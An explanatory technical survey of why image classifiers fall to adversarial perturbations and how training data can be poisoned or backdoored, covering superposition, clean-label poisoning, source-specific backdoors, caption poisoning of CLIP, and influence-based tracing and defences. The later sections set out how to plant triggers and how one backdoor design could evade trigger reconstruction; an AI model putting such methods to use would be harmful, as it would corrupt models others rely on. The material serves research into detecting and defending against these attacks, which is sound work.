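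Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how concentrated real classes are. They drew the tightest box they could around the pictures of each class, aligned with the directions in which those pictures vary, and computed its volume. For an average class of vegetable seeds at 96 by 96 pixels, the volume was about e^(−80,000) of the cube. For a class that small, the theorem's guarantee applies only to changes of about 96% of the brightness range per value. Each box enclosed only 300 photographs and their rotated, cropped or filtered copies, so the true classes are probably larger, but they would have to be enormously larger for the guarantee to cover small changes.

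Even though the theorem fails, a robust classifier may not exist. Pal, Sulam and Vidal proved in 2023 that such a classifier requires at least one class to be concentrated in this way. The classes also have to be far enough apart, and nobody knows how to check that for real photographs.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore tested whether larger pictures are easier to attack. They shrank the same pictures to squares of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side and trained a separate network for each size. With four designs, four training or defence methods and three datasets, this made 192 networks. The datasets were vegetable seeds, food, and synthetic pictures sorted by the image generator that made them. For the network that was hardest to fool at each size, the table gives the root-mean-square change per value, in brightness levels, that was enough to fool it on 90% of the pictures.

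| | Seeds | Food | Image generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 pixels, any wrong class | 6.6 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 64 pixels, chosen class | 12.9 | 8.5 | 4.0 |
| 400 pixels, any wrong class | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 400 pixels, chosen class | 2.5 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| 400 pixels, hardest chosen class | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.2 |

The required change per value fell by a factor of 2.4 to 4.7 as the pictures grew. The larger pictures were "easier" only in the sense that a fainter change was enough. On the seed pictures, the L2 size of the change rose from 2.9 to 4.6, because the larger pictures have 39 times as many values. If the extra pixels had only repeated the old ones, the change per value would have stayed the same. If the L2 size had stayed the same, as the theorem about the cube suggests, the change per value would have fallen by a factor of 6.25. The measured decreases lie between these two cases.

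Results from the CLIP-based design suggest that the size of the network's input isn't the whole cause. This design resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before processing it, so the network always receives the same number of values. Yet on the seed pictures, the change per value needed to fool the undefended version fell by a factor of about 3. Larger originals give the attacker finer patterns to alter, and may also give the network finer patterns to rely on.

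### What it costs to choose the target

The table also shows how much harder it is to make a model call a cat a fish than to make it call the cat anything other than a cat. Targeted attacks needed a change per value about 1.5 to 2 times as large as untargeted ones when averaged over target classes, and 1.7 to 2.5 times as large for the hardest target. This difference is moderate, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found no pair of classes for which the attack was practically impossible. They tuned the step size for the untargeted attacks but fixed it for the targeted ones, so some of the difference may come from a less careful search.

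They also extended the theorem about the cube to targeted attacks. If each class fills at least a share V of the cube, reaching a chosen class takes an additional L2 distance of at most about

√(ln(1/V) / π)

With V at one thousandth, this is about 1.5, however many pixels the picture has. As the number of pixels grows, an L2 size of 1.5 becomes a fainter change per value, so the extra change should eventually become negligible. In the experiments, the ratio between targeted and untargeted changes fell steadily on food pictures and almost steadily on seeds. On the generator pictures, it fell at first and then rose above its starting value.

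The theorem depends on the same unrealistic assumption about how photographs are spread. It also assumes that "fish" fills about a thousandth of the cube, but a network might assign nearly all static to one class and leave "fish" with far less. Measurements of how large a change is needed to switch the network's answer are therefore better evidence than the formula.

### Errors in simple and untrained networks

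In high dimensions, a network can also make errors that random testing would never find. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two spheres, one inside the other, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million new random points. But its decision boundary was an ellipsoid, and most of the ellipsoid's axes were too short or too long to stay between the spheres, so some points on each sphere were on the wrong side. The data contained no faint cues, and the correct rule was to measure the distance from the centre.

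Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, studied an untrained convolutional network with random weights and one output, whose sign determines the class. They proved that, for a given picture, one gradient step of bounded length changes its predicted class with a probability of at least 95%.

Their proof sketch shows why. The output is at most some constant a, its slope is at least C, and the slope changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. If a and C are both 1, the output starts no higher than 1, and the slope stays at 2/3 or more over a distance of 2. Moving down the slope that far lowers the output by at least 4/3, so its sign changes. This is a rigorous version of the linearity account, because the argument works only if the slope stays nearly constant along the way.

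For most pictures, the step's length is on the order of ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the picture's L2 length and d is its number of values. For a mid-grey picture this is 0.5, which at 224 by 224 pixels is about a third of a brightness level per value. The true distance is some multiple of this, which the theorem doesn't specify. The theorem also assumes a fixed number of layers that don't widen much and smooth nonlinear functions. The smoothness assumption excludes the common function that replaces negative results with zero, though Daniely and Mehalel expect a similar proof to work for it.

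The theorem shows that a network can be fragile without having learned any cues. But training can change both the size of the output and its slope, so the theorem doesn't establish that a trained network is fragile for the same reason.

### Features that share directions

A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if the features' directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. This works because a photograph normally contains only a few of the possible features. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples.

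Suppose that a layer's values h are a sum of feature directions f₁, f₂ and so on, each of length 1 and multiplied by the amount a of that feature in the picture:

h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …

The network reads the amount of fish by multiplying h with the fish direction and adding up the products. The result is

a(fish) + Σ aᵢ (fᵢ · f(fish))

where the sum runs over all other features. If their directions were at right angles to the fish direction, every term in the sum would be zero. In superposition, many are not. An attacker who changes each feature by δᵢ adds Σ δᵢ (fᵢ · f(fish)) to the fish reading.

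Suppose the attacker raises 500 unrelated features by 0.02 each, and each feature's direction overlaps the fish direction by 0.1. Each change adds only 0.002 along the fish direction, but together they add 1.0. If the 500 changes had random signs, their typical total would be only about 0.04. Networks can learn to ignore interference of that size by subtracting a small constant, but the same constant won't stop a coordinated change of 1.0. Elhage and colleagues suggested this link between interference and adversarial examples in 2022, when they introduced the toy models that much of this work uses.

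The unrelated features can matter more than the fish feature itself. In a layer with two dimensions and three features, cat might have the direction (1, 0), fish (0, 1) and lorry (−0.6, 0.8). Evidence of a lorry would then raise the fish reading and lower the cat reading.

| | Cat | Lorry | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence in the original picture | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Network's reading | 1 | −0.44 | 0.2 |
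| Evidence after the change | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Network's reading | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.68 |

Only the evidence of a lorry has changed. The picture still contains more evidence of a cat than of anything else, but fish now has the highest reading.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied networks of this kind. Each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence in total, so they could recompute the true class after every attack. The network first squeezes the evidence into fewer dimensions than there are classes and then computes the logits from what remains. For a given L2 size, the change that lowers the cat margin most is

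δ ∝ Wᵀ(w(fish) − w(cat))

where W is the matrix that does the squeezing and the two w's are the class weight vectors. Each input therefore changes in proportion to how well its direction matches the difference between the fish and cat directions. In the example above, the best change is in the ratio −1 for cat, +1 for fish and +1.4 for lorry.

They then compared this formula with the changes that PGD found. The cosine similarity (at most 1) was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30. Random directions scored about 0. But in a linear network, the formula is the gradient of the margin, which PGD is designed to follow, so the two would agree whether or not overlapping features caused the weakness.

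The experiments that change the overlap are better evidence. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attacks at each tested size produced no adversarial examples. Adding classes without adding dimensions steadily lowered robust accuracy. When they forced one class to stay at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs.

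Wilkinson and Anley, in *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, made a similar comparison on handwritten digits. Their network computes a set of features and sends them down two branches, one of which compresses them into two dimensions and then expands them again. On ordinary digits the branches were about equally accurate, at 95.8% and 94.3%. When the input was a pattern combining features of a 3 and a 0, the plain branch weakly favoured 3, but the compressed branch classified it as a 5 with high confidence. Wilkinson and Anley don't claim that this explains ordinary attacks. Their pattern is also easy to see, which adversarial changes normally aren't.

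### Evidence from larger networks

Gorton and Lewis tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions, using toy networks that had 20 dimensions to represent 100 features. When the features were made rarer, the networks packed more of them in and generally became easier to attack, although vulnerability dipped when they stored features in opposite pairs along the same axis. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In the one pair of networks they examined closely, features overlapped about twice as much in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Some robust networks were also harder to fool than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

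Gorton and Lewis couldn't measure superposition directly in ResNet18, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, because nobody knows its true list of features. Instead, they trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's values using a few active features from a long list. The approximations were more accurate for adversarially trained networks than for the ordinary one. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. But adversarial training may also remove faint cues, which would leave fewer features to rebuild. In that case, the faint cues could cause the fragility, and the reduced superposition could be only a side effect.

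They also counted active features under attack. In the last stage of the network, ordinary pictures activated an average of 126 features and pictures attacked with PGD activated 351, as the account predicts. But pictures attacked with a single gradient step activated only 128. A single step is a weaker attack, but if the account is right, it should also involve interfering features.

Stevinson and colleagues tested vision transformers with a narrow layer added just before the class scores, or logits. For each successful attack, they checked whether overlap between class directions predicted how the logits changed for classes other than the source and target. For example, an attack that changed the model's label from truck to car also raised the ship logit and lowered the horse logit. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions,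 but only 0.16 when it had ten. The account therefore worked best on a network of little practical use, which classified only 58.7% of clean images correctly, compared with 89.3% for the network with ten dimensions.

The results for the networks with ten dimensions also count against a strong version of the account. Their class directions barely overlapped, yet attacks of 2 brightness levels still succeeded, whereas the toy networks with enough dimensions had no adversarial examples. Overlap in earlier layers could explain the difference, but the experiment covered only the last layer. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

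The effect also arose without a deliberately narrow layer. Increasing weight decay, a standard training method that keeps weights small, reduced the number of dimensions the transformer effectively used from 29 to 6, while the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. A setting that engineers choose for other reasons may therefore increase the overlap.

### Class regions that are too large

Salvatore and colleagues studied the set of pictures that a network confidently assigns to a class. They defined the cat region, for example, as every possible picture that the network gives a probability of more than 90% of being a cat. To collect examples, they started from random static and changed it step by step to raise that probability until it passed 90%.

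They measured the dimension of each region with the participation ratio, which is the square of the summed variances in all directions divided by the sum of the squared variances. Three equal variances, say 1 each, give 3² / 3 = 3. Variances of 100, 1 and 1 give 102² / 10,002, or about 1.04, because nearly all the variation is in one direction.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, each class region had a participation ratio (a measure of its effective number of dimensions) of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while the real photographs of each class had a ratio of about 10. A second method, which compares the distances from each picture to its two nearest neighbours, gave about 20 dimensions for the photographs and at least 500 for the network's class regions. On ImageNet, the class regions of an ordinary ResNet-50 had more than 130,000 dimensions out of 150,528. CLIP's region for a string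 of gibberish had about as many dimensions as its region for "a photo of a bedroom".

According to this account, a region that extends in almost every direction will pass close to almost every picture, including any picture of a cat. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model in which they place ellipsoids of different dimensions at random in the CIFAR-10 cube. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid fell from about 500 when the ellipsoid had few dimensions to about 50 when it had all 3,072. That is still too far for a normal attack to reach, since changing every value by 8 brightness levels moves a picture a squared L2 distance of only 3.

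They then tested the account on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different robust accuracies. In the more robust networks, the regions had fewer dimensions, down to about 250 for the best, and were farther from random static. In a few classes of the most robust networks, the collected examples looked like a horse, a dog or a deer rather than noise. Those regions had between 80 and 307 dimensions. A network with 43% robust accuracy had more than 1,300 dimensions in every class, and all its examples looked like noise.

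The method used to collect the examples weakens this evidence. Random static varies in all 3,072 directions. If a fragile network needs only a slight change to call static a cat, the finished examples will be almost the same static and will vary in almost as many directions. A high dimension may therefore only reflect how easily the network is fooled, not explain it. The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks, which are generally less confident, so the static has to be changed more to reach it.

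A region can also have many dimensions and still be small. A tiny ball has as many dimensions as the space around it but lies far from most points in that space. The 18 networks also differ in how they were built and trained, so the correlation doesn't establish that a smaller region makes a network robust. A direct test would be to train networks to have smaller regions without showing them any attacked pictures, then measure whether robust accuracy rises.

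### Why attacks transfer

A complete account must also explain why a change computed to fool one network can also fool another. High dimension may put a wrong class close to every picture, but it can't explain this alone, because two networks could have their nearest boundaries in unrelated directions. Two networks with independent random weights would generally have unrelated gradients, so the changes in the theorem by Daniely and Mehalel shouldn't transfer between them. Separately trained networks must therefore have something in common that random ones lack, and the obvious candidate is their training data.

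Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks that learn from similar photographs pick up the same faint cues, so reversing a cue affects all of them. They supported this by training several network designs on their mislabelled pictures. The designs that learned most from the changes were also those the original attack fooled most often. Nakkiran's results fit this explanation, because changes that he had selected not to fool other networks also taught a fresh network nothing useful.

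Stevinson and colleagues propose instead that the data determine how features overlap. They trained toy networks from different random starts on three kinds of data. When the inputs were independent, the networks arranged their features in different ways, and an attack on one fooled another only 5% of the time. When inputs occurred in linked pairs, the rate was 33%. When a common pattern linked all the inputs, the networks learned almost the same arrangement, and the rate was 98%. Rotating the whole arrangement makes no difference, because the best attack depends only on the angles between features.

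The two mechanisms lead to the same prediction about most real networks, because networks trained on similar data tend to share both cues and arrangements. The toy experiment favours shared arrangements as a cause, since the correct rule for choosing the class was the same in all three conditions. But no one has separated the two mechanisms this way using photographs.

### Which accounts can be true together

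Most of these accounts describe different parts of the same process, and they conflict only when someone claims that one of them is the main cause. Photographs may contain faint cues for fish, a layer may store those cues in overlapping directions, and a nearly linear response may let an attacker add up thousands of small effects. An image with more pixels would give the attacker more effects to add up. Together, these factors could cause the region of images that the model labels as fish to extend close to most pictures of cats.

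The explanations differ most on what the attacker's change adds to the picture. Ilyas and colleagues say it adds faint but real signs of a fish. On the superposition account, it can add traces of unrelated things, such as lorries and horses, that the network misreads as fish. Stevinson and colleagues also argue that no cue is fragile in itself, because the same cue can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which directions it overlaps. Gorton and Lewis similarly reinterpret the training experiment, arguing that a fresh network can learn from mislabelled pictures because the changes combine parts of features that are useful in their own right.

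An experiment could separate these claims by changing the pictures and the overlap independently, then measuring robust accuracy with a strong attack.

| Change to the training | If faint cues are the main cause | If overlap is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Same pictures, but features can't overlap | Still easy to fool | Much harder to fool |
| Faint cues removed, same amount of overlap | Much harder to fool | Still easy to fool |

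If both changes made the network harder to fool, both causes would contribute. If neither did, the linear response or the number of pixels would be the more likely explanation. The networks would need similar accuracy on unaltered images, since a network that has learned less could differ for other reasons.

Ilyas and colleagues tried something close to the second change. They used an adversarially trained network to rebuild the training pictures with mainly the cues that network relied on. Ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures then produced a partly robust network. This result supports the faint-cue account but isn't conclusive, because they didn't hold the overlap constant, and a network with fewer cues to store may also pack them less tightly.

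The first change is harder to make. Gorton and Lewis know of no way to control superposition throughout a real network, and the narrow layers that Stevinson and colleagues used control it only at the last step. Widening every layer wouldn't be enough, because a wider network might store more features.

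## Errors planted in the training data, and tracing them back

A network can also learn to call a cat a fish because someone tampered with its training pictures, which is known as data poisoning. The attacker doesn't need access to the finished network, and the photograph it later gets wrong can be completely ordinary. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, sorts poisoning by its effect. Availability poisoning makes the network worse in general, which its owner will usually notice in routine accuracy tests. Targeted poisoning changes how the network labels a few chosen pictures, and backdoor poisoning changes how it labels any picture that contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Either can make the network call a cat a fish while leaving its accuracy in routine tests almost unchanged.

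The table shows what the attacker adds to the training set in each case.

| Attack | Added to the training set | Do the labels look right? | What the network gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Cats labelled "fish" | No | Cats like the mislabelled ones |
| Clean-label poisoning | Slightly altered fish labelled "fish" | Yes | A few chosen cats, unaltered |
| Backdoor | Pictures of any class with the trigger, labelled "fish" | No | Any picture with the trigger |
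| Clean-label backdoor | Fish with the trigger, labelled "fish" | Yes | Any picture with the trigger |
| Source-specific backdoor | Cats with the trigger labelled "fish", and other classes with the trigger and their correct labels | Not for the cats | Only cats with the trigger |

### Wrong labels

Suppose an attacker relabels a random 10% of the cat pictures in the training data as fish. Nothing distinguishes these pictures from those of the other cats, so unless the network memorises them, it does best by giving every cat a fish probability of about 10%, and it still predicts "cat". To make the network call all cats fish this way, the attacker would have to relabel more than half of the cat pictures, and anyone who looked through them would notice.

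Relabelling only one recognisable kind of cat, such as grey kittens, as fish is more efficient because the network can learn to call that kind a fish. Vassilev and colleagues call this subpopulation poisoning and cite an impossibility result for defences against it. Changing the model's prediction for a single test picture takes even fewer wrong labels. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) found in *Datamodels* that, for half of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, mislabelling 35 well-chosen training pictures out of 50,000 was enough.

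### A fish with the features of a cat

Often the attacker cannot choose the labels. Someone might post pictures online, where a company's program collects them and its staff label what they see. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, designed an attack for this situation. To make a network call one particular cat a fish, the attacker starts from a picture of a fish and looks for the altered picture p that minimises

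‖f(p) − f(cat)‖² + β‖p − fish‖²

Here f gives the feature values in the last layer before the logits. The first term pulls the features of p towards those of the cat, and the second keeps its pixels close to the fish, so that people still label it "fish". (Shafahi and colleagues use "target" for the attacked test picture, here the cat, and "base" for the picture they alter.)

Each round of the search takes a gradient step on the first term and then moves every pixel value part of the way back to the original. If a value was 100 in the fish image and the gradient step raises it to 110, the return step might bring it to 108. The constant β controls how far back the values move.

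Before retraining, the network would probably call p a cat. Retraining with p labeled "fish" moves the decision boundary until p is on the fish side, and since the cat picture has almost the same features as p, it usually ends up there too. If the two pictures' features were identical and stayed fixed during retraining, the last layer would give both pictures the same logits.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a network that classified pictures as dogs or fish. They took an Inception network already trained on ImageNet, froze every layer except the last, and retrained the last layer on 900 pictures of each class plus one poison. They repeated the experiment for each of 1,099 test pictures, 698 dogs and 401 fish. The network gave the chosen picture the wrong label every time, with a median confidence of 99.6%. Accuracy on the test set fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%.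 When they added cats as a third class, all 100 attacks succeeded.

The 100% score depends on the small training set. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and was trained on only 1,801 pictures, so some choice of weights could fit every label, including the poison's. Shafahi and colleagues say that 100% is not generally achievable.

### Altering pictures already in the training set

A year earlier, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, had attacked the same task by altering existing training pictures rather than adding new ones. They used a gradient through the training process to estimate how changing a training picture's pixels would change the retrained weights and, through them, the loss on a chosen test picture. They moved each pixel value a small step in the direction that raised that loss, retrained the last layer, and repeated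 this 100 times.

The network had originally labelled 591 of 600 test pictures correctly. Attacking each of the 591 separately, Koh and his co-author flipped 57% of the labels by altering one of the 1,800 training pictures, 77% by altering two, and all but one by altering ten. A single altered training picture could also affect several test pictures, and one made the network label Koh's dog a fish in 16 of 30 photographs.

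That training picture contained both a dog and a fish, and the network classified it with less confidence than any other. Ambiguous pictures are effective targets because their high loss gives them more influence on the weights. The attack also changed pictures in directions where the other training pictures varied little, so few of them counteracted the change. Koh and Liang therefore expected larger training sets to be harder to attack.

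They required each altered picture to round to the same 8-bit pixel values as the original. Taken literally, this means saving the altered picture as an ordinary image file would erase the attack. Shafahi and colleagues instead describe the limit as 2 brightness levels, and their attack still succeeded every time under that limit. The 57% and 100% figures are not directly comparable, because one method alters a picture and the other adds one.

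### What changes when the whole network retrains

With frozen features, the last layer can fit a poisoned image only by moving its boundary, which turned by an average of 23 degrees in the dog-and-fish experiment. When every layer can change, training can instead fit the image by changing its features. Shafahi and colleagues tried to make a small CIFAR-10 network call an aeroplane a frog by adding one poisoned frog to its training data. The early layers changed so that the poisoned frog's features moved back among those of other frogs. The last layer's boundary hardly moved, and the aeroplane kept its correct label.

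The poison is an adversarial example for the old weights, so retraining on it with its correct label is small-scale adversarial training and removes the weakness that the attack relied on.

To counter this, Shafahi and colleagues made 50 poisons from 50 different pictures and blended the chosen test picture faintly into each one. At 30% opacity, every pixel value is 0.3 times the value in the chosen picture plus 0.7 times the value in the picture it is blended into. The network then had to separate the chosen picture from 50 varied pictures that contained traces of it. About 60% of attacks made it call a bird a dog. Attacks meant to make it call an aeroplane a frog succeeded 53% of the time for random aeroplanes and 70% of the time for those the network had been least sure of. In the example they examined, the attack failed without the blending, without the feature matching, or when all the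 poisons were made from one picture.

These results come from a network with 74.5% accuracy on clean images, retrained from already trained weights for only ten passes through the data. People often can't see a 30% overlay on a 32-by-32-pixel picture, but it would probably be more visible in a full-size photograph.

Later attacks work under weaker assumptions. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) builds poisons that transfer to networks the attacker doesn't know. *MetaPoison* (2020) claims the first successful clean-label poisoning of deep networks trained from random weights. The attacker wants to lower the loss for "fish" on the chosen cat, but that loss depends on the final weights, which depend on the poisons. MetaPoison solves this nested problem approximately instead of relying on a feature match that training can undo.

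### Backdoors for every class and for one

In the first backdoor attack on image classifiers, published by Tianyu Gu and colleagues in 2017, the attacker adds a small patch to some training pictures and changes their labels to a target class, such as "fish". The trained network then labels any picture with the patch as a fish. Unlike an adversarial patch, this trigger doesn't need an optimised pattern, because the network learns to respond to it during training. Vassilev and colleagues list triggers that look natural, including reflections, sunglasses and earrings.

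A clean-label backdoor adds the trigger only to correctly labelled pictures of fish. It typically needs more poisoned pictures than a backdoor that uses false labels, probably because the network can already recognise the fish from their scales and shape, so learning the trigger does little to reduce its training error.

A backdoor that works on every class can be very simple, because the trigger only has to become a feature with a large fish weight. As with universal perturbations, raising the fish logit alone would convert dogs too, so a source-specific backdoor needs more. The training pictures of dogs with the trigger, still labelled "dog", penalise the simple solution. The network can solve the problem with a feature such as

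max(cat + trigger − 1, 0)

which is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 when only one of them is. A large fish weight on this feature affects cats that carry the trigger and nothing else.

Such a backdoor could also escape some defences, such as trigger reconstruction, which searches for a pattern that reliably makes a network misclassify test pictures. If the search uses pictures of all classes together, a pattern that works only on cats will look weak. Searching each source class separately would find it more easily, but ImageNet would then need 999,000 searches, one for each ordered pair of classes, instead of 1,000, one for each target class.

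### Estimating the influence of one training picture

When a network labels a cat as a fish, someone may want to know which training pictures caused the error. The direct test is to remove a picture, retrain the network and see whether the label changes. Doing this for each of a million pictures would take a million training runs. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics, estimate the result without retraining.

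Let R(w) be the average training loss and w* the weights that minimise it. At a minimum the slope is zero, so ∇R(w*) = 0. Now give one training picture z a little extra weight ε. The best weights shift by some amount Δ, to the point where the new total slope is zero:

∇R(w* + Δ) + ε∇L(z, w* + Δ) = 0

For a small shift, the slope of R is approximately HΔ, where H is the matrix of curvatures, which gives the rate at which each slope changes as each weight changes. The slope of z's own loss hardly changes. This leaves HΔ + ε∇L(z) ≈ 0, and therefore

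Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇L(z)

Each of the n training pictures has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. The effect on the test picture is the slope of its output with respect to the weights, multiplied by Δ. Koh and Liang use the test loss as the output. With the cat-minus-fish margin m instead, the estimated change is

(1/n) ∇m · H⁻¹∇L(z)

If this is positive, removing z would raise the margin, so z contributed to the error.

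A toy model has one weight w and ten training pictures, each with the loss (w − v)²/2. Nine pictures have v = 0 and one has v = 1, so the best weight is their average, 0.1. The curvature is 1, and the slope for the odd picture is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. The formula predicts that removing this picture will change w by −0.09, while the true change is −0.1. With 1,000 pictures instead of ten, the estimate would be only 0.1% too small.

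H is far too large to write out for a normal network, since a million weights would give it a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang compute its effect on one vector at a time. They checked their estimates on handwritten digits by removing influential pictures one by one and retraining. The estimates closely matched the actual changes for a linear classifier and had a correlation of 0.86 with them for a convolutional network. However, the convolutional network had only 2,616 weights, and each retraining run started from the weights the network already had.

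Larger networks don't meet the assumptions of the derivation. Training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, and the loss has many low regions, so a fresh run can end in a different one. Some curvatures can be negative, in which case H⁻¹ no longer describes a return to a minimum. Koh and Liang added a constant to the curvatures to correct for this. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) found in *TRAK* that influence estimates poorly predicted the results of retraining standard image and language networks.

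Rough estimates of influence can still help find mislabelled training examples. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a collection of emails marked as spam or not spam, then ranked the emails by how much each one influenced its own loss. Checking them in that order found flipped labels faster than checking the emails with the highest loss first. The most influential training pictures need not look like the test picture, though. Some of those that most helped the Inception network recognise a fish showed dogs.

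### Learning the effects from many retrained networks

Datamodels avoid the assumptions about curvature by actually retraining. Ilyas and colleagues train many networks on random subsets of the training pictures, commonly half of them. For each network they record the margin of the test picture, defined as the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. They then fit a linear formula that predicts the margin from the list of pictures included:

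predicted margin = θ₀ + sum of θᵢ over the included pictures

A penalty on the size of the θ values sets many of them to zero. The large values that remain usually belong to pictures that resemble the test picture.

Suppose a cat picture has a predicted margin of −0.4 when the network trains on the full training set, and ten fish pictures in that set each have a θ of −0.05. Without those ten, the predicted margin is −0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1, so the label should change to "cat". One can check this by removing the ten pictures and retraining several networks.

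Ilyas and colleagues ran removals of this kind with sets of 10 to 1,280 pictures. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on satellite pictures. They also looked for the smallest set of training pictures whose removal would make the model mislabel a test picture it had labelled correctly. Removing fewer than 40 was enough for a fifth of 300 CIFAR-10 test pictures, and retraining confirmed more than 90% of their estimates.

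Those figures are much better than anything influence functions have shown on deep networks, but getting them takes a lot of computation. The CIFAR-10 experiment with half-size subsets required training 300,000 networks. At the reported speed of 40,000 networks a day on a machine with eight graphics processors, that takes more than a week, even though the networks are small and the pictures are tiny. The same networks can, however, be reused for every test picture.

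Datamodels also describe the average network that a training procedure produces. If one network labels a cat as a fish because of its random starting weights, and most retrained copies don't, the training pictures cannot explain the difference.

Groups of similar poisons cause another problem. If an attacker added 50, a random half of the training set will usually contain between 18 and 32 of them. Almost every network will therefore have trained on some of the poisons, so predicting the effect of removing all 50 means extrapolating beyond the data used to fit the formula. Removing one poison at a time is worse, because the other 49 may still cause the error.

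### TRAK

Park and colleagues designed TRAK to match the accuracy of datamodels with far fewer networks. It approximates the trained network with a model that is linear in the weights, using each picture's gradient with respect to the weights as its features. For a classifier, this reduces the problem to logistic regression, which already has a good formula for estimating the effect of leaving out one training example.

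A gradient with millions of entries is too long to work with, so TRAK multiplies it by a random matrix to get a much shorter vector φ. This approximately preserves how well the gradients of different pictures align. Leaving out two factors that had little effect, the score of training picture i for test picture z is

φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

The rows of Φ are the short vectors of all the training pictures, and pᵢ is the probability the network gives to picture i's own label. If that probability is 99%, the picture's score is multiplied by 0.01, and if it is 60%, by 0.4. TRAK averages the two parts of the formula over several networks, each trained on a random subset of the pictures, and then moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.1, a score of 0.25 becomes 0.15 and a score of 0.05 becomes zero.

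To check the scores, Park and colleagues drew 100 random halves of the training set and trained five networks on each. For each test picture, they added up the scores of the pictures in each half, then compared how these totals and the networks' actual outputs ranked the halves. TRAK did about as well as datamodels with, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation. This tests overall prediction well, but removing a random half changes thousands of small effects at once. To trace a poisoned label, it also helps to remove the top-scoring pictures and retrain.

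*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyzes theoretically where the errors in TRAK's estimates come from. The leave-one-out formula adds almost no error. The linear approximation adds a lot, although it still separates highly influential pictures from unimportant ones. Projecting the gradients onto too few dimensions can hide the influential pictures altogether. The formal results assume fewer weights than training examples, but most image networks have many more weights.

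### Poisoned captions

An attacker can poison image-text models such as CLIP, which learn from captions instead of class labels, by changing the captions. If a picture of a cat with a trigger has the caption "a photo of a fish", training pulls the vectors for the image and caption together. When a user later supplies a list of classes that includes fish, the model can label a cat with the trigger as a fish. The survey *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) reports that a small number of poisoned image-caption pairs can plant behaviour that carries over to many later uses of the model.

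Nicholas Carlini and Andreas Terzis showed early on that replacing captions with text about an unrelated class could poison CLIP. According to *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), which builds its attacks from the text, most later work concentrated on triggers in the images and neglected the text. It also describes RoCLIP, a defence that trains each picture with the most similar caption from a pool rather than its own, so a cat with a fish caption would often train with a cat caption. This should work best early in training, before the model has learned to associate the trigger with fish.

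Another defence looks for poisoning after training. *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) trained CLIP from scratch with 1,500 poisoned pairs added to the data, then compared the poisoned CLIP's list of the objects in each picture with a list from a separate model that divides pictures into regions. If CLIP lists a fish and the other model finds only a cat and a small square, the square may be a trigger. But the second model receives CLIP's list as a prompt, so it could repeat the error, and an ordinary mistake by either model also produces a mismatch.

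### The limits of detection

Defenders can also look for poisoned pictures by checking the features of the training data. In the attack by Koh and Liang, altering a picture moved its pixels by less than 1% of the typical distance between a training picture and the average of its class, but moved its features by about the full typical distance. A picture of a fish whose features lie among those of cats is therefore worth checking. Vassilev and colleagues report that such filters work better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data and worse against small, stealthy attacks. Most defences against backdoors were designed for convolutional networks and fixed triggers, so triggers that change from picture to picture may evade them.

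Some defences guarantee that a limited number of poisoned examples cannot change a predicted label, without having to find those examples. One of them divides the training set into separate parts, trains a network on each and takes a vote. If 100 networks vote 80 to 20 for "cat" over "fish", each poisoned example can change at most one network's vote, so 29 of them would still leave "cat" ahead by at least 51 to 49. The drawback is that each network learns from only a hundredth of the data.

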